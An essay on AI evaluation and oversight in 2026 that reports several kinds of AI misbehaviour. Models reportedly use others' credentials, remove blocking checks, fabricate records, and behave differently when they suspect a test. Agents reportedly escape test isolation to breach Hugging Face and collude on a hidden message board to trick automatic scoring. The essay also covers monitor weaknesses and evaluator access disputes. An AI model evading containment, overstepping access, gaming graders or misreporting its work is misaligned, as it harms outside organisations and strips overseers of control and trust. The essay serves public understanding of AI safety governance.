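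OpenAI lists several limits to monitoring. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff also use models differently from the public. Most importantly, developers need to learn whether a model can cause a catastrophe before it causes one in real use.

To find rarer failures, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents change the task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings are useful even if the model suspected a test, because it misbehaved anyway. If the agents find nothing, the model may have been safe,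 or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

### How far the comparison with cars goes

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the test, so investigators could look for the instructions in its code and for the people responsible. A model's response to tests usually emerges from training, so there may be no single piece of code to find and no one who intended the response. In this respect models are more like the 73 diesels, which did well on the official cycle whether or not their software detected it.

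The remedy also worked better for cars. Driving on a road removes most of the signals Volkswagen's software used to detect a test, and the instruments measure the pollution itself. A manufacturer could still tune a car to the temperatures and driving styles the road test allows, but it would have to keep emissions low in much of ordinary driving. AI evaluators can rarely test for the most serious harms under real conditions, and a model may still recognise a more realistic simulation.

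Another idea evaluators could borrow from the road test is to measure the gap between the test and real use and correct for it. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its warning test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare models. But the gap ranged from 10 to 37 points across six models, which is too variable for a single correction. Developers also cannot measure the gap for harms so rare that real use provides no cases to compare.

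## AI testing after the incidents of 2026: new limits and new rules

A road test removes most of the clues that a diesel car's software can use to detect a laboratory test, and it adds little danger to ordinary traffic. AI evaluators have a harder choice. An agent (an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps) may behave differently once it can reach the internet or other people's accounts. Testing it with real access can reveal behaviour that a contained test can miss, but the agent may then harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, agents from at least two developers entered the systems of outside organisations during tests that were supposed to be contained.

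### How agents under test reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which left the isolation controls as the main protection for outsiders.

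Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

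Running many agents at once makes containment much harder. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and that agent can pass its discovery to the others. To bring the figure down to 1%, each agent's chance would have to be about one in 120,000. By the 3/n bound, showing this from clean trials alone would take roughly 360,000 of them.

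The test was also a poor measure of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test collection were impossible to break into in the intended way, according to readers discussing it on the forum LessWrong. An agent that kept to the rules could not get full marks, so a very high score would have been a sign of cheating.

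OpenAI's own investigation found that, weeks earlier, its staff had missed warning signs that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in May and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. If that is right, stronger isolation solves only part of the problem, because the agents would still look for a way out.

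METR and Redwood could not judge the test arrangements as a whole, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. They had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that these agents have much worse judgement than people. The researchers also could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it removed the most direct way to find out why it had behaved as it did.

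Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The problem is probably wider, as METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The investigations would examine how training and working conditions produced the behaviour, much as the NTSB looked beyond the faulty sensor and asked why Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong.

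### Pauses and stricter containment

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping an unsafe test protects outsiders immediately, but a long halt would leave the developer with less evidence about each new model.

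Anthropic later delayed the training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained frontier model, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The wait is useful because internal use can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in that attack as a prototype the company never intended to release, so a pre-release check would not have covered it.

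### Safety cases before training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI set out how it might do this before large training runs. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the proposal at length on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

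Under the proposal, OpenAI's staff would document how they contain and monitor the model, review the tasks and grading used in training, and test whether the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Colleagues who disagree would explain in advance how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and staff would need the technical means to pause it or return to an earlier version. After an incident, staff would investigate the cause and publish their findings.

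A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the system does not exist yet, so nobody can measure its capabilities. The case has to depend largely on results from earlier models, which is a reduced assessment, and on containment strong enough to hold a model that turns out more capable than expected.

Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be far better than existing practice but still not enough for very advanced models. He worries that a list of known risks will omit the one that matters. He also wants OpenAI to treat any attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, because blocked attempts are probably more common than successful ones and would give earlier warning.

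### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of internal tests stopping a product. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

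Here the tests worked as a substitute should, because a faulty model did badly on them. OpenAI used the predecessor as the reference product and did not pass the new model for being nearly as good. But the second fault also illustrates the dilemma. Evaluators can see whether an agent misuses outside tools only if the test includes such tools or a convincing imitation, and a model may recognise an imitation. They could instead use real systems whose owners have agreed to the test, but an agent might still go beyond those systems.

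OpenAI made the decision itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business, and the company hopes to train future models from the same base. If OpenAI had decided the results were good enough, no American regulator would have had to approve them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR and Redwood tried a closer form of outside review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI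 received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

The exercise is good evidence that testers with internal access find problems that outside tests would miss. It also shows that the public may see little of the evidence. The evacuation analyses that the FAA left in manufacturers' files had the same weakness.

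On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies under a separate business arrangement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

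OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The table combines details from thezvi, Mother Jones and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later test the monitoring | One run at first, and less than METR had proposed in October |
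| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Informal conversations matter because an employee may know about a problem that nobody has written down. At Boeing, some authorised employees raised concerns about MCAS that never reached the FAA.

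OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access". They would examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

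In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence the decision while discussions continued. According to Elbadil (2026), a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the part in question was the complete training run of a frontier model.

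The published terms support each side on some points. OpenAI had divided the work into two stages, which fits Chen's description of "initial" access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the terms also limited Apollo to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. But OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural, for the first stage. And even a complete training run cannot show whether models misbehave during internal use, which was one of the claims Apollo agreed to assess.

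If OpenAI gives wider access later, the disagreement will have been mostly about timing. Otherwise, Apollo will have received less than the announcement described. Nightingale had already concluded that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". The talks were still going on when Faisal reported them on 5 December.

Apollo could complain in public because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. These rights are an improvement on the summer exercise, because readers who know what an evaluator could not examine are less likely to mistake a narrow result for a broad one. Buyers of Kingspan's K15 insulation could have made that mistake.

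### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI can require a developer to test its model, to let someone audit its tests, or only to disclose what it has done. The table shows which of these each rule requires. It uses the 2025 versions of the two California bills.

| Rule | What it obliges |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Testing by the developer |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Disclosure, and following the developer's own published safety framework |
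| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure |
| California's SB 813 | Nothing, because certification would be voluntary |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors, but no audit by itself |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable, though companies pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator |

The EU has the strongest of these rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to NPR, the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. The voluntary Code of Practice does require them, except for sufficiently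 similar models.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets large developers choose how they test for catastrophic risks, but requires them to publish their methods and follow them. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach. SB 813, a California bill, would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify models and given developers who used them some protection from lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, concerned auditors' conduct, not how much auditing a developer needs.

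Most of these rules focus on models that developers sell or release. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy the Californian and European laws. Its risk process covers models used only inside the company in some cases, when a model might get around oversight. The model that attacked Hugging Face may well fit that description, but disclosure after such an incident does not let a regulator question the containment beforehand.

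Congress could change the American rules through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. It would make much of California's and New York's approach federal law and add an emergency power to shut systems down, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also introduce licensing for developers with very large revenue and AI spending, but it would permanently override state laws even if the federal official responsible for enforcement did nothing. Courts may act sooner. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general says were 80 incidents of lost control, and Florida has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until an outside party approves its safeguards.

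None of these rules limits substitutes the way the fire and aviation rules do. English fire guidance allows an assessment in lieu of test only where a real test is impractical, and the FAA accepts an evacuation analysis only with equivalent data from tests. A similar AI rule might bar a developer from using a written biology exam to show that its model gives no help in a laboratory if the developer could run an uplift trial. Article 55's requirement for state-of-the-art methods could develop into such a rule, but it does not yet specify which kinds of evidence are too weak for which claims.

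### The planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write some common standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and is modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. A government regulator does oversee the brokers' organisation, so the comparison is weakest on oversight, the point critics would challenge most.

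SAFA would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise and money, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

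Accrediting auditors could be SAFA's most useful job, since anyone can currently call themselves an AI evaluator. But if developers fund and govern the body that approves their auditors, that body needs strong rules against interference. A commercial body had certified Grenfell Tower's panels, but their manufacturer had concealed an unfavourable test from it.

### Binding tests and immature methods

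The case for binding requirements is largely that developers have more bargaining power than outside evaluators. An evaluator who refuses poor terms may lose access to the model, whereas a developer cannot replace a regulator with a more accommodating one. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and he wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

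Amodei also wants binding rules. He has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that can block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Large developers may be able to afford compliance more easily than small ones, but his proposal would also restrict Anthropic.

The objection is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that accuracy is getting worse as systems become more complex. OpenAI adds that an agent's result depends on its tools, its budget and the software around it, so two laboratories could test the same model and get different results. If a law named one benchmark, every model could soon pass it or recognise it as a test.

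Others object to the bureaucracy. Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* reports that Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House adviser, said an agency requiring a team of lawyers before each release would put "sand in the gears". The companies planning SAFA later approached him to run it. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, as arguing that the industry has to look deeper than rules and laws, at its culture.

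The methods are still immature, which is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark or pass mark into law, but a much weaker reason to let developers decide how much time evaluators get, whom they may speak to, and whether to disclose failed tests. Legislators could settle those points now and let a regulator revise the technical methods as they improve. Fixing more than that in law would risk repeating the problem with the 1974 nuclear rule, whose cladding limits still stood in 2026, years after the regulator's own staff had asked to replace them.
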